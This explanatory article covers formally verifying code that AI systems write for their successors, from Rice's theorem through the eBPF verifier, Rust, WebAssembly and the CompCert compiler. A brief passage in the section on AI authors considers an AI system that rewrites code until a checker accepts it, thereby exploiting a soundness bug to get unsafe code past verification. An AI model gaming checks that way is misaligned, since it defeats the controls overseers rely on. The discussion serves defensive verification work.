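# Verifying code that AI systems write for their successors, given that program behaviour is undecidable in general

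## AI-written successor code and what Rice's theorem rules out

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that uses mathematical proof to establish what a program does. Testing checks a program on only some inputs, while a proof covers every input. The field dates from the 1960s, and engineers have mostly used it where faults have serious consequences, as in aircraft controls, processor designs and cryptographic software. The companies that build the most capable AI systems now let those systems write most of their software, including the software that trains and runs the next generation. People cannot read all of that code closely, so formal verification could be very useful as a mechanical way to establish what it does.

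In 1953, the American logician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given nontrivial property. The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular program is correct, and some programs with machine-checked proofs of correctness are in daily use.

The programs at issue are those that train and run a *successor system*, an AI system whose training or operation relies on code that an earlier AI system wrote or changed. *Training code* produces the model. It loads data, defines the model, computes gradients (the direction in which to adjust each of the model's internal numbers), makes those adjustments through an optimiser, spreads the work over many chips and computes rewards. *Deployment code* runs the finished model and limits what it can access. It includes the inference server that answers requests, the permissions, the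 sandbox, the logging and the update system.

### How much of the code AI systems write

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published the most detailed figures. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and that a tracking system could attribute to Claude. It is probably too low, because the tracking has gaps and the remaining lines include auto-generated files that no person typed. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more when they include scripts and experiments. A typical engineer there merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because line counts measure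 only quantity.

AI systems generate 75% of Google's new code, which human developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The share was 25% in October 2024 and 50% in autumn 2025. These figures cover the whole company, most of which does not build AI models. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every human day. The software developer Willison (2026) reproduced an OpenAI chart showing that the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 in late August. Neither OpenAI figure gives the share of code written by AI, but both suggest heavy use of AI.

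Some of this code runs the models themselves. Willison also transcribed a November 2026 video for investors in which Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, described moving Claude onto AMD's chips for the first time. He said earlier moves to a new kind of chip had taken dozens of engineers months. This time a Claude model called Mythos did it in three days with "basically no human intervention", and Claude ported or wrote almost all of the GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on the chip. A faulty kernel can return slightly wrong numbers without crashing, and later computations then use those numbers. An earlier Anthropic postmortem, which Willison mentions in the same post, described bugs that affected only the company's deployments on Google's TPU chips.

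AI systems also rewrite training code. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns against reading these multiples as speedups of real training runs, since they depend on how slow the starting code was. The exercise is relevant to verification because the AI system rewrites the code heavily, and only a finite set of checks is there to catch subtle errors.

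Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though some components had been automated with humans still involved. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, nevertheless described recursive self-improvement (AI systems helping to design, train and debug their successors) as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true if AI speeds up some steps but slower ones limit overall progress. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement with his remark. At Anthropic, Claude increasingly chooses how to reach goals that people still set.

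Anthropic reports that human code review is now a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer reads each proposed change before it can merge. The company's retrospective analysis found that this reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai and missed the rest. The sample includes only bugs that caused incidents, so the catch rate for other bugs could be quite different. When Claude wrote the change, the author and reviewer also come from the same family of models and may miss the same bugs.

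### Programs, specifications and checkers

The running example is a small piece of reinforcement learning code that reads a model's answer and returns a number, the reward. Training pushes the model towards answers that get higher rewards. Suppose the designers want every reward to lie between 0 and 1, so that no single answer can outweigh the others.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Program | A finite text that a machine can execute | The forty lines of the reward routine |
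| Semantic property | A property of what a program does, as opposed to how its text looks | Never returning a number above 1. (Having forty lines is a property of the text.) |
| Specification | A precise statement, in a formal language, of what a program must or must not do | For every input *x*, if the routine returns a value *v*, then 0 ≤ *v* ≤ 1 |
| Sound | Describes a checker that never accepts a program violating the specification | A checker that rejects every program is sound, and useless |
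| Complete | Describes a checker that never rejects a program meeting the specification | A checker that accepts every program is complete, and just as useless |
| Certificate | Data supplied with a program that lets a simple checker confirm a property quickly | In arithmetic, the factors 83 and 97 certify that 8,051 is not prime: one multiplication confirms it |
| Trusted base | Everything that must be correct for a guarantee to hold | The checker, the specification, the assumed behaviour of the chip, and the chip itself |

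A routine that runs forever without returning anything satisfies the specification in the table, because the condition applies only to values the routine returns. Designers who also want the routine to return an answer every time must add that as a second requirement.

Even if every step of a proof is correct, its guarantee can fail because the machine assumed in the trusted base differs from the real one. For example, computers usually store fractions in a floating-point format, which includes a special value, "not a number", for the results of operations such as 0 divided by 0. Any test of whether this value is larger or smaller than another comes out false. Suppose a routine returns 0 if the computed reward is below 0, 1 if it is above 1, and otherwise the reward unchanged. "Not a number" fails both tests, so the routine returns it, and it can then spread into every number in the model.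 A proof that treats rewards as ordinary real numbers would show that the routine always returns a value from 0 to 1, but on the real machine it doesn't.

### Rice's theorem and its proof

A program may never finish on some inputs, so it computes a *partial function*, which may give no output for some inputs. A partial function is *computable* if some program computes it. Let *P* be any set of partial computable functions, thought of as the acceptable behaviours. *P* is trivial if it contains every partial computable function or none of them, and non-trivial otherwise.

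By Rice's theorem, if *P* is a non-trivial set of partial computable functions, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program computes a function in *P*.

Rice's theorem applies only to properties of a program's input-output behaviour. Whether a program halts within 1,000 steps on the input 5 can be decided by running it for 1,000 steps. This does not contradict the theorem, because a fast program and a slow one can compute the same function, so no set *P* corresponds to the property. Properties such as "never writes to a forbidden file" do fall under the theorem if the list of files written counts as part of the output.

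The proof relies on Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm decides whether an arbitrary program halts on an arbitrary input. If such an algorithm *H* existed, we could write a program *K* that takes a program's text as input and uses *H* to check whether that program halts when given its own text. *K* then loops forever if *H* outputs "halts" and stops if *H* outputs "runs forever". When *K* is given its own text, it does the opposite of what *H* predicts, so *H* is wrong in either case and cannot exist.

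Rice's theorem follows by showing that a decider for *P* would solve Turing's problem.

1. Consider the empty function, which gives no output for any input. A program that loops forever computes it. Assume that the empty function lies outside *P*. (If it lies inside, run the same argument on the set of functions outside *P*; a decider for either set becomes a decider for the other by swapping yes and no.)
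2. *P* is non-trivial, so it contains some function. Pick a program *g* that computes one.
3. Take any program *q* and any input *w*. Write a new program *T* which, on input *x*, first runs *q* on *w* and throws the result away, and then runs *g* on *x* and returns the output.
4. If *q* halts on *w*, then *T* always gets to its second stage and computes the same function as *g*, which is in *P*. If *q* runs forever on *w*, then *T* never gets there and computes the empty function, which is outside *P*.
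5. Suppose an algorithm *D* decides membership of *P*. Give it the text of *T*. The answer "yes" means that *q* halts on *w*, and "no" means that it does not. *D* would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. So *D* does not exist.

Nobody has to run *T* at any point. Building it only means pasting three texts together.

For the reward routine, the empty function meets the specification in the table, so the swapped case of step 1 applies and *g* should be a program that breaks the specification, such as one that always returns 2. *q* can be a short program that searches through all positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and all exponents *n* above 2 for a case where *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*, and halts if it finds one. The combined program searches first and then returns 2, so it violates the specification exactly if Fermat's Last Theorem is false. Pierre de Fermat stated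 the theorem around 1637 and Andrew Wiles completed a proof in 1994, so the program is harmless because it never returns anything. But to correctly accept this program of about a dozen lines in 1990, a checker would have had to settle a question that mathematicians had been unable to answer for three and a half centuries.

### What a checker has to give up

A checker that was sound, complete and certain to finish on every program would accept every program whose function is in *P* and reject all others. It would be the algorithm *D*, which cannot exist, so every real checker lacks at least one of these three properties.

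Test suites give up soundness. They finish, and with well-chosen tests they do not reject correct programs, but a routine can pass a million tests and fail on the next input. The correctness checks in Anthropic's speed exercise have the same weakness. A checker can instead give up the guarantee of finishing. It runs the reward routine on all possible inputs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and rejects it as soon as a value falls outside the range. This search never rejects a good program and never accepts a bad one, but it may run forever on a good one. Compilers for many common languages give up completeness. Java's compiler rejects any method that reads a local variable unless fixed rules show that an earlier line has set it. If one line sets the variable when *n* exceeds 2, and a later line reads it only when *n* exceeds 2, the compiler rejects the program even though it is correct,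 and the programmer has to rewrite the line.

Where an undetected fault could do serious harm, a checker should stay sound, and completeness is the natural property to give up. A sound checker's acceptance means the same thing whoever wrote the code and whatever their reasons, which matters when the author is an AI system. Verified compilers, translation validation and proof-carrying code all keep soundness, and they draw on four ways of working within the limit set by Rice's theorem.

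The most direct way around Rice's theorem is to restrict the programming language. If a language allows only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, every program finishes and the halting problem does not arise. This restriction alone does not make every property automatically checkable. Consider a routine that takes four numbers and returns 2 if they form a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem and 0.5 otherwise. It needs no unbounded loop and always finishes, but deciding whether it ever returns 2 amounts to deciding whether the theorem is true. Language designers who want automatic answers have to restrict the language further or settle for simpler properties.

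A checker can also reject some good programs, as Java's does, and leave the programmer to write a version that passes. How well this works depends on how often the checker rejects useful code and how hard that code is to rewrite.

Asking for a certificate moves the hard part of verification, finding the right statement to check, from the checker to the code's author. Whoever writes a loop usually has a reason for believing that it behaves correctly, for instance that a running total stays between 0 and the number of items read so far. If the author writes that reason down, the checker only has to confirm that it holds at the start, that each pass through the loop preserves it, and that the required property follows from it at the end.

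Finally, a checker can examine one translation or one run at a time. A few lines of code can confirm that one output is in order and contains the same items as the input, while proving that a sorting program works on all lists may take much more effort. If a run fails the check, the user loses the result of that run, and the check doesn't guarantee anything about the next one.

### Finding a proof and checking one

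Certificates work because checking a proof is much easier than producing one. A formal proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A program checks the proof by comparing each line with the axioms and rules. This takes no insight and always ends, and the time needed depends on the length of the proof.

Finding a proof can also be mechanical, though impractical. A program can generate every possible text in order of length and check each one. If a proof exists, the program will eventually find it. If none exists, the search never ends, and no computable formula can determine when to stop. Suppose a computable formula took the length of a provable statement and gave an upper limit on the length of its shortest proof. Consider statements of the form "*q* halts on *w*", in a proof system that proves no false ones. Whenever *q*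 does halt, a complete record of the run amounts to a proof. So if one checked every text up to the limit and found no proof, *q* would have to run forever. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any such formula, therefore, some short statements have proofs, but none within the limit it gives.

Some true statements have no proof in a given system. Suppose a system proved every true statement of the form "*q* does not halt on *w*" and no false ones. One could then decide the halting problem by running *q* on *w* while searching for a proof that it never halts, since one of the two would have to succeed. So if a system proves no false statements of this kind and a program can check its proofs, there is a program that runs forever without the system containing a proof of it. Kurt Gödel published the first result of this kind in 1931. The same limit applies to the reward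 routine. If the routine runs such a program before a line that returns 2, it meets the specification because it never reaches that line, but no proof in that system shows this. Adding a new axiom can settle that one case, but the argument then applies to the enlarged system.

Undecidability matters less to working programmers than it may seem to. People rarely write a useful program without some idea of why it works, and with enough work they can usually turn that idea into a proof. Programs that are correct for no provable reason exist, but generally someone has to construct them deliberately.

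### Finite machines and the cost of exhaustive checking

Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with *n* bits of memory can be in at most 2ⁿ states. If it runs without outside input or random choices and enters the same state twice, it will repeat the same cycle forever, so a program that has not halted after 2ⁿ steps never will. Halting is therefore decidable in principle for a real machine, and so are the properties that Rice's theorem covers.

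This helps little in practice, because real machines have too many possible states to check one by one. One kilobyte of memory is 8,192 bits, which allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, and a single chip in a training cluster has many millions of kilobytes. Even a function that keeps no memory between calls can have too many inputs to test exhaustively. If it takes two 64-bit numbers, there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible pairs, and trying them all at a billion pairs a second would take some 10²² years. Tools that reason about whole ranges of values at once often do far better. An SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas over numbers, bits and arrays can be satisfied, may check such a function in seconds, or may run overnight without finishing. On real hardware the obstacle is the amount of computation required, and the same four workarounds apply, because each reduces that amount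 as well as making checking possible.

### Arbitrary programs and chosen ones

Rice's proof constructs the program *T* by putting an unrelated computation before a simple routine, specifically so that nobody can tell whether the routine will ever run. A checker that must give the right verdict on every program submitted has to handle *T*, but a company that accepts code only with a proof attached can reject it.

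The author can also change the program to make it easier to verify. Suppose the reward comes from a long computation that nobody can analyse. The author can add a final step that returns the result *v* if 0 ≤ *v* ≤ 1 and returns 0 otherwise. The proof that the routine never returns a number outside this range then has two short cases, whatever the earlier code computes. A "not a number" result also fails the test and becomes 0. This property is undecidable for programs in general, but it is easy to prove for this one, provided the earlier code is guaranteed not to overwrite or jump past the final step. The proof does not show whether the rewards are any good, which is a different and much harder specification.

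Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, but an author who must supply a proof, whether a person or an AI system, can choose a program whose proof is easy from the many that would do the job. The theorem therefore does not imply that nobody can verify a safe AI system.

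## Restricting the language so that accepted programs are safe

Some programming languages allow only programs that a simple procedure can check. The author has to write each program in a form that fits the language's rules, but the procedure always gives an answer.

### Types and loops that must end

The most familiar rules of this kind are *type systems*. A type system gives each expression in a program a type, such as whole number or text, and the compiler rejects the program if an operation receives the wrong one. For example, if *a* and *b* are whole numbers, then so is *a* + *b*. In a simple type system, the compiler works outwards from the smallest expressions without running the program, so it always finishes. Language designers justify the rules by proving, for the whole language, that a program that passes can always take its next step and still passes after that step. No run can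 therefore reach an operation whose input has the wrong type.

The drawback, as with Java's rule about unset variables, is that the compiler rejects some correct programs. For example, it rejects a routine that would return a word instead of a number only if a certain test failed, even if that test never fails.

Every program in a *total* language halts, which simple types do not always guarantee. The usual rule is that a function may call itself only on a smaller piece of its input, such as the rest of a list, so the calls eventually stop. The proof assistants Lean and Rocq apply similar rules to functions used in proofs.

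A total language always leaves out some programs that halt on every input, including its own interpreter. Suppose its programs are *p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and one of them is an interpreter *u*, where *u*(*n*, *x*) is the output of *pₙ* on input *x*. The language could then also express *d*(*n*) = *u*(*n*, *n*) + 1. But *d* is itself some *pₖ*, so *d*(*k*) = *pₖ*(*k*) + 1 = *d*(*k*) + 1, which is impossible.

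A program that is guaranteed to halt may also take too long to be useful. Ten nested loops of a million repetitions each take 10⁶⁰ steps. Some useful programs, such as an inference server waiting for requests, should never halt. Programmers can write the code that handles one request in the restricted language and call it from an ordinary loop written outside that language.

### Tracking ranges of values

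Memory safety often depends on exact numbers. An array of eight elements has positions 0 to 7, and reading position 8 returns whatever lies next to the array in memory. *Abstract interpretation*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot set out in 1977, handles such cases by running the program on sets of possible values. If *x* lies in [*a*, *b*] and *y* lies in [*c*, *d*], then *x* + *y* lies in [*a* + *c*, *b* + *d*]. The method is sound as long as each computed set contains every value the real operation could produce. The set may also contain other values, which can cause the method to reject some safe programs.

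Suppose a program reads a byte, which lies in [0, 255], and takes the remainder after dividing by 8. The result lies in [0, 7], so the checker accepts it as an index into an eight-element array.

Now suppose *n* lies in [0, 4], and the program computes *m* = 4 − *n* and then *i* = *n* + *m*. The checker calculates that *m* lies in [0, 4] and *i* in [0, 8]. It rejects the program because 8 is out of bounds, although *i* is always 4. This happens because the checker stores a separate range for each variable and doesn't record how *m* depends on *n*. More elaborate methods record such relationships but take longer.

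The author can fix the program by adding a line that returns 0 if *i* is greater than 7. On the path that continues, the range of *i* is then [0, 7]. A range checker can automatically confirm the final step added to the reward routine in the same way.

### The Linux eBPF verifier

Linux uses this method to protect its kernel, the part of the operating system with full control of the machine. Users can add small programs to the kernel, for instance to filter network traffic or trace system activity. They usually write these in C, compile them to a simple instruction set called eBPF, and ask Linux to load the result. Before the program runs, a verifier examines it in two passes, as the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* describes.

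The first pass checks the program's structure and rejects it if some instructions can never run. It also rejected all loops until Linux 5.3 introduced bounded loops in 2019.

In the second pass, the verifier simulates the program one instruction at a time along its possible paths. It records what each register (a small storage slot in the processor) and each slot of working memory could contain: no value yet, an ordinary number, or a pointer to a particular kind of memory. Copying a pointer gives another pointer, but adding two pointers gives an ordinary number, which the program cannot use to access memory. The verifier records the result of looking up an entry in a shared table as "pointer or null", and the program must rule out null before using the pointer.

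For each number, the verifier tracks the smallest and largest possible values and which bits are known. If the program tests whether a number is greater than 8, the verifier uses a minimum of 9 on the path where it is and a maximum of 8 on the other path. Similarly, if the program tests whether a packet contains at least 14 bytes, the verifier lets it read those 14 bytes on the path where the test succeeds.

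Every branch can double the number of paths, so 30 branches in a row can give over a billion. The verifier reduces the work by *pruning*, which *Making Sense of State Pruning* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025) illustrates. At certain instructions, the verifier saves its current record. If it later reaches the same instruction by another path, and the new record fits inside one it has already found safe, it stops checking that path. For example, if the rest of the program is safe whenever a register lies in [0, 10], the verifier doesn't need to check the rest again when the register is 0.

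According to the Linux kernel documentation's *BPF Design Q&A*, the verifier still stops after exploring one million instructions, and a program can use only 512 bytes of working memory. LWN's *BPF loop verification with scalar evolution* (2026) reports that the verifier usually works through simple loops one repetition at a time, so a harmless loop can reach the instruction limit. The verifier also rejects a program that reads a register before writing to it, or that handles a pointer correctly on one branch but not on the other.

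An accepted program usually runs as machine code inside the operating-system kernel, with few further checks. It can call only the functions that Linux provides for its type of program, and these functions are part of the trusted base. Some tracing programs can call a function that reads any kernel memory, so a program that passes every check can still expose secrets.

The eBPF verifier rejects many safe programs. Starovoitov (2025), an eBPF maintainer, quoted in *bpf* the developer Hao Sun's result that the verifier could accept 403 of 512 previously rejected programs with extra proofs. Acceptance can also change between versions of Linux. The documentation promises that later versions will accept every program that earlier ones did, but *In search of a stable BPF verifier* (Alden, 2025) reported that new versions do break existing programs.

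### Rust and WebAssembly

Rust, which is used for much the same work as C, gets most of its memory safety from its type system. The compiler's *borrow checker* tracks references, which are pointers to values that belong to another part of the program. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* (2024) summarises the checker's rules. A reference must not outlast the value it points to. At any point, a value may have either one reference that can change it or any number that can only read it.

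Suppose a program keeps a reference to the first item of a list while adding another item. If the list has run out of room, adding the item moves the list and frees the old memory, which the reference still points to. Rust's compiler rejects the program because it changes the list while the reference is still in use. Rust's rules also exclude some harmless designs, such as lists in which neighbouring items hold ordinary references to each other.

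Programmers can get around the rules by marking code `unsafe`, but they are then responsible for getting it right. Ordinary Rust code often depends on `unsafe` code in libraries. *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust* (Bae, 2026) describes how Microsoft researchers used AI tools to find flaws in Rust's standard libraries. Safe code could trigger some of these flaws. Banning `unsafe` in new code therefore doesn't remove the need to trust the libraries it uses.

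WebAssembly, an instruction format for programs in browsers and on servers, relies more on checks made while a program runs. A validator checks types beforehand. Each program usually has its own block of memory, and the software running it stops any access outside that block.

| Fault | eBPF | Rust without `unsafe` | WebAssembly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Array index out of range | The verifier rejects the program unless it can show that the index is in range | The program stops when it reaches the bad access | The access may corrupt the program's own data, but cannot leave its memory |
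| Use of freed memory | The verifier rejects it for the objects it tracks | The compiler rejects the program | Possible within the program's own memory |
| Endless loop | The verifier rejects the program | Possible | Possible, unless the operator sets a limit |

Wasmtime, a popular WebAssembly system, can stop a program after a set number of instructions, according to a reader's comment on LWN's *BPF as a safer kernel programming environment* (2022). Run-time checks like this avoid rejecting good programs in advance, but they take time on every run and may stop a program halfway through a task. A commenter on LWN's *Is BPF just a worse version of WebAssembly* (2025) argued that eBPF is acquiring more run-time checks too, because complicated code is too hard to analyse automatically.

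### Soundness bugs in the checkers

A *soundness bug* makes a checker accept a program that it should reject. Ordinary testing tends to miss such bugs because nothing crashes when the checker accepts the program, as *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025) explains for eBPF.

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* reported tests of four ways to find this kind of silent error with language models. In *agentic code review*, the model reads the source code and tests its suspicions. In an *informal correctness proof*, it tries to argue that the code always obeys some rule, and looks for a bug where the argument fails. *Fuzzing* runs the program on many generated inputs. *Symbolic execution* treats inputs as unknowns and works out which values lead down each path through the program.

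*Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test on 21 known bugs from four widely used open-source projects, including the database SQLite. The researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the code from before each fix and ran each method three times per bug. A bug counted as found if the model produced an input on which the old and fixed versions behaved differently. Claude had only the code in the "blind" trials, while in the "informed" trials it also had the rule that the bug broke.

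| Method | Found blind | Found informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | 8 | 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 | 13 (the symbolic execution engine itself confirmed 2) |
| Fuzzing | 0 | 1 |

Knowing the rule made a very large difference. Newer models also did better. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The set is small, though, and *Linux, к твоему контролёру есть вопросы* (Antipov, 2026) points out that newer models remember some of the old bugs from training. The runs also turned up 316 other bugs in old versions of the software. Of these, 189 were already known or fixed, and Anthropic is reporting the remaining 127.

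Anthropic then looked for new bugs in current software, and Claude used informal proofs to find more than 100 soundness bugs in the eBPF verifier. The rule that the recorded range must always contain the real value is unusually easy to state, which may have helped. One bug, present since 2020, could let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. According to Antipov, the kernel's developers have received all the reports and been releasing fixes in recent months.

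Claude also found several dozen problems in the Rust compiler. One is that the compiler accepts a short program that reads memory after freeing it, even though the program contains no `unsafe` code. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Rust developers traced this bug to a change in April 2019, and that it was still open on 3 December 2026, along with about 178 similar issues. Anthropic describes the Rust findings as bugs rather than security vulnerabilities in the usual sense. Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers, asked people who knew Rust well to confirm the example before he filed it, and more candidates are waiting for the same check.

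The quality of AI-assisted reports varies widely. Willison (2026) quoted the developer Willy Tarreau, who said in April that the Linux kernel's security list was receiving 5 to 10 reports a day, up from 2 or 3 a week about two years earlier, and that most were now correct. In July, Starovoitov (2026), in *Summer vacations and "Won't Fix" bugs*, complained that three out of four AI-generated patches for supposed eBPF bugs were wrong. Tarreau was describing reports and Starovoitov patches, but both kinds of submission make more work for maintainers.

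Developers can also verify parts of the checker itself. Rutgers University's *Verifying the eBPF Verifier in the Linux Kernel with Agni* describes a tool that checks whether the verifier's range calculations are sound by turning them into logical formulas. Linux developers now run the tool in their automatic testing. *AI Assisted Formal Verification of the DPDK eBPF Verifier* (2026) describes similar work on a separate verifier in a networking toolkit. Covering that verifier with tests would have required thousands of them, because there are hundreds of instructions with dozens of corner cases each.

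### When the author is an AI system

Restricted languages should suit AI authors in one respect, because an AI system can try many versions of a program with little effort, whereas a person may spend an afternoon rewriting a safe program to satisfy the eBPF verifier. The AI system still needs to know why a version was rejected. By late August 2026, Linux developers had merged a redesign of the verifier's error messages to make failures easier to understand. Alden (2026) reported in *BPF in the agentic era* that Starovoitov had presented ideas at a developers' meeting earlier that year for adapting eBPF to coding agents.

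But an AI system that rewrites its code until the checker accepts it may end up with a program that exploits a soundness bug. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts one in a million unsafe programs, and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one unsafe program gets through is about 0.001% after ten attempts and about 63% after a million. A system that is only trying to write correct code will probably reach a safe version long before that. The danger is much greater if its goal is the unsafe behaviour, or if its training rewards a result that only unsafe code can deliver.

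Many soundness bugs matter little when the code's authors are honest. In October 2026, jsnell reported another hole in Rust's borrow checker (*struct's lifetime requirements can be bypassed via covariant field assignment*). According to *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026), the Rust project says the flaw is 11 years old and that exploiting it requires deliberately malicious code. A contributor to the Rust user forum discussion *Bug still unresolved since 2015 (cve-rs)* argued that Rust's guarantees are meant to catch developers' mistakes, not to make untrusted code safe to run. Rust can therefore catch many of an AI system's accidental errors, but it protects only weakly against a system that is trying to get harmful code accepted.

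AI systems can help close these holes as well as find them, and each fix protects against every later author. For now, code from an untrusted AI system should run inside a separate barrier, such as a sandbox, even if it has passed the checker. The barrier can also have flaws. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave Claude about 350 chances to exploit a bug in Firefox's WebAssembly component, and it succeeded. The bug was in the compiler, which turned valid WebAssembly into machine code that behaved differently.

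## Compilers proved correct once for all programs

A checker may approve a program's source code, but the machine runs the compiler's output, which can behave differently, as the Firefox bug shows. A *verified compiler* comes with a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program does. This one proof covers every program it compiles, so its users don't have to prove anything about the translation.

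The first proof of this kind, from 1967, covered a compiler for arithmetic expressions. The best-known verified compiler is CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues first released in 2008. It translates almost all of the C language into assembly code, a readable form of machine code.

### The correctness theorem

Let *S* be a source program and *C* the compiled program. Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, defines a program's behaviour as what the outside world can observe: its inputs and outputs, in order, and whether it stops, runs forever or goes wrong. Running time and memory use do not count. Write *S* ⇓ *B* if *S* can show behaviour *B*. The theorem then has two conditions and a conclusion:

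If the compiler turns a source program *S* into compiled code *C* without reporting an error, and *S* cannot go wrong, then every behaviour of *C* is also a behaviour of *S*.

The compiled program may have fewer behaviours than the source. C lets a compiler choose the order in which a program evaluates some parts of an expression, so a source program might be allowed to print either "ab" or "ba". A compiled version that always prints "ab" satisfies the theorem.

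"Going wrong" means performing an operation that the C standard leaves undefined, such as reading outside an array. After that, the standard allows the program to do anything, and compilers use this freedom when they optimise. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes a case from Native Client, Google's software for running untrusted code. A routine cleanup of the source introduced an undefined operation, and the compiler turned one of the sandbox's safety checks into an instruction that does nothing. CompCert's theorem would not have covered that program, because it applies only to source that never goes wrong. Someone has to establish that first, for instance with a sound checker.

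Once a compiler has been proved correct, any specification of behaviour that holds for the source also holds for the compiled program. For example, if a proof about the source shows that a reward routine returns only values from 0 to 1, its machine code also returns only values in that range.

### Why Rice's theorem does not prevent the proof

No algorithm can decide whether two arbitrary programs behave the same, because for a fixed program *g*, "computes the same function as *g*" is a non-trivial property and Rice's theorem applies. But a compiler proof only has to compare each source program with the output that a fixed algorithm derives from it, using rules that the developers know in advance.

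Suppose a program searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. A compiler translates its loops and comparisons into machine instructions without determining whether the search ever ends. The compiler's correctness proof shows, without any number theory, that the compiled search ends if and only if the original does.

The theorem also allows the compiler to fail. Leroy points out that a compiler that reports an error for every program would satisfy the theorem but be useless. Developers rely on ordinary testing to check whether the compiler accepts the programs people need. The errors can be reasonable, and CompCert's *Context and motivations* gives the example of a function with more than 4 gigabytes of local variables, which no 32-bit machine could run.

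### A simulation proof, step by step

Most of these proofs use *simulation*, which means showing that the compiled program can follow the original step by step. A simple example is constant folding, a pass that does arithmetic on known numbers during compilation instead of at run time. Here *n* is an input, and the pass changes only line 2.

| Line | Original | After the pass | Known before this line |
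|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* := 4 | *a* := 4 | nothing |
| 2 | *b* := *a* + 3 | *b* := 7 | *a* = 4 |
| 3 | *c* := *b* × *n* | *c* := *b* × *n* | *a* = 4, *b* = 7 |
| 4 | print *c* | print *c* | *a* = 4, *b* = 7 |

The proof has to work for every program, including those with jumps and loops. If several lines can lead to the same place, the pass keeps only the known values that all of them share.

1. Define a *state* as the current line number together with the value of every variable. Executing one line takes the program from one state to the next and may print something.
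2. Say that a state of the original program *matches* a state of the new one if both are at the same line, all variables have the same values, and those values agree with the "known" column for that line.
3. The starting states match. Both programs begin at line 1 with the same inputs, and nothing is known yet.
4. Suppose two states match and the original program executes a line. If the pass left the line alone, the new program does exactly the same thing. If the pass replaced an expression with a number, it calculated that number from the known values. Those values are correct in this state, so the expression gives the same number, and both programs store it.
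5. The next states also match. The pass works out what is known at the next line only from what was known at this one and from the effect of the instruction, so the "known" column is still correct.
6. By induction on the number of steps, the two programs stay matched for the whole run. They print the same things, and either both stop or neither does.

The developers would get stuck at step 4 if the pass did arithmetic differently from the machine. With unsigned 32-bit numbers, 4,294,967,295 + 1 gives 0, because the true sum does not fit in 32 bits. A pass that calculated 4,294,967,296 would be wrong only in this rare case, which tests could easily miss but the proof has to cover.

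The argument shows that every behaviour of the source program is a behaviour of the compiled program, but proving the theorem requires the converse, that every behaviour of the compiled program is a behaviour of the source. The converse follows if the compiled program is deterministic, because it then has only one possible behaviour for given inputs, which must be the one it shares with the source.

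Harder passes need a looser definition of matching. A processor has only a few registers, so CompCert lets two variables share one if the program never needs both at once. The register can't hold both values, so Leroy's proof requires agreement only for variables that the program may still read. When a pass deletes instructions, the original program takes steps while the new one takes none, and the proof must also show that this cannot go on forever.

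Correctness proofs for separate passes are easy to combine. Suppose one pass turns *S* into an intermediate program *I*, another turns *I* into *C*, and both are correct. Then every behaviour of *C* is a behaviour of *I*, and every behaviour of *I* is a behaviour of *S*, so every behaviour of *C* is a behaviour of *S*. If either pass reports an error, the whole compiler does. Developers can therefore prove a large compiler correct one pass at a time, as long as they define precisely what programs mean in each intermediate language.

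### What CompCert covers and how fast its code is

CompCert has 15 verified passes and 8 intermediate languages between C and assembly code. In 2009, the development consisted of 42,000 lines written for the proof assistant Rocq and had taken about three person-years. The compiler's algorithms made up 14% of those lines, the definitions of the languages 10%, and the proofs 76%, which is more than five lines of proof for each line of the algorithms.

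According to CompCert's manual, about 90% of the compiler's algorithms are verified, including all optimisations. The unverified parts include some early simplifications of the C text, and the assembler and linker that turn assembly code into a finished program. An external tool also prepares the source before CompCert reads it. Some of these stages have no mathematical specification, so their correctness cannot yet be proved.

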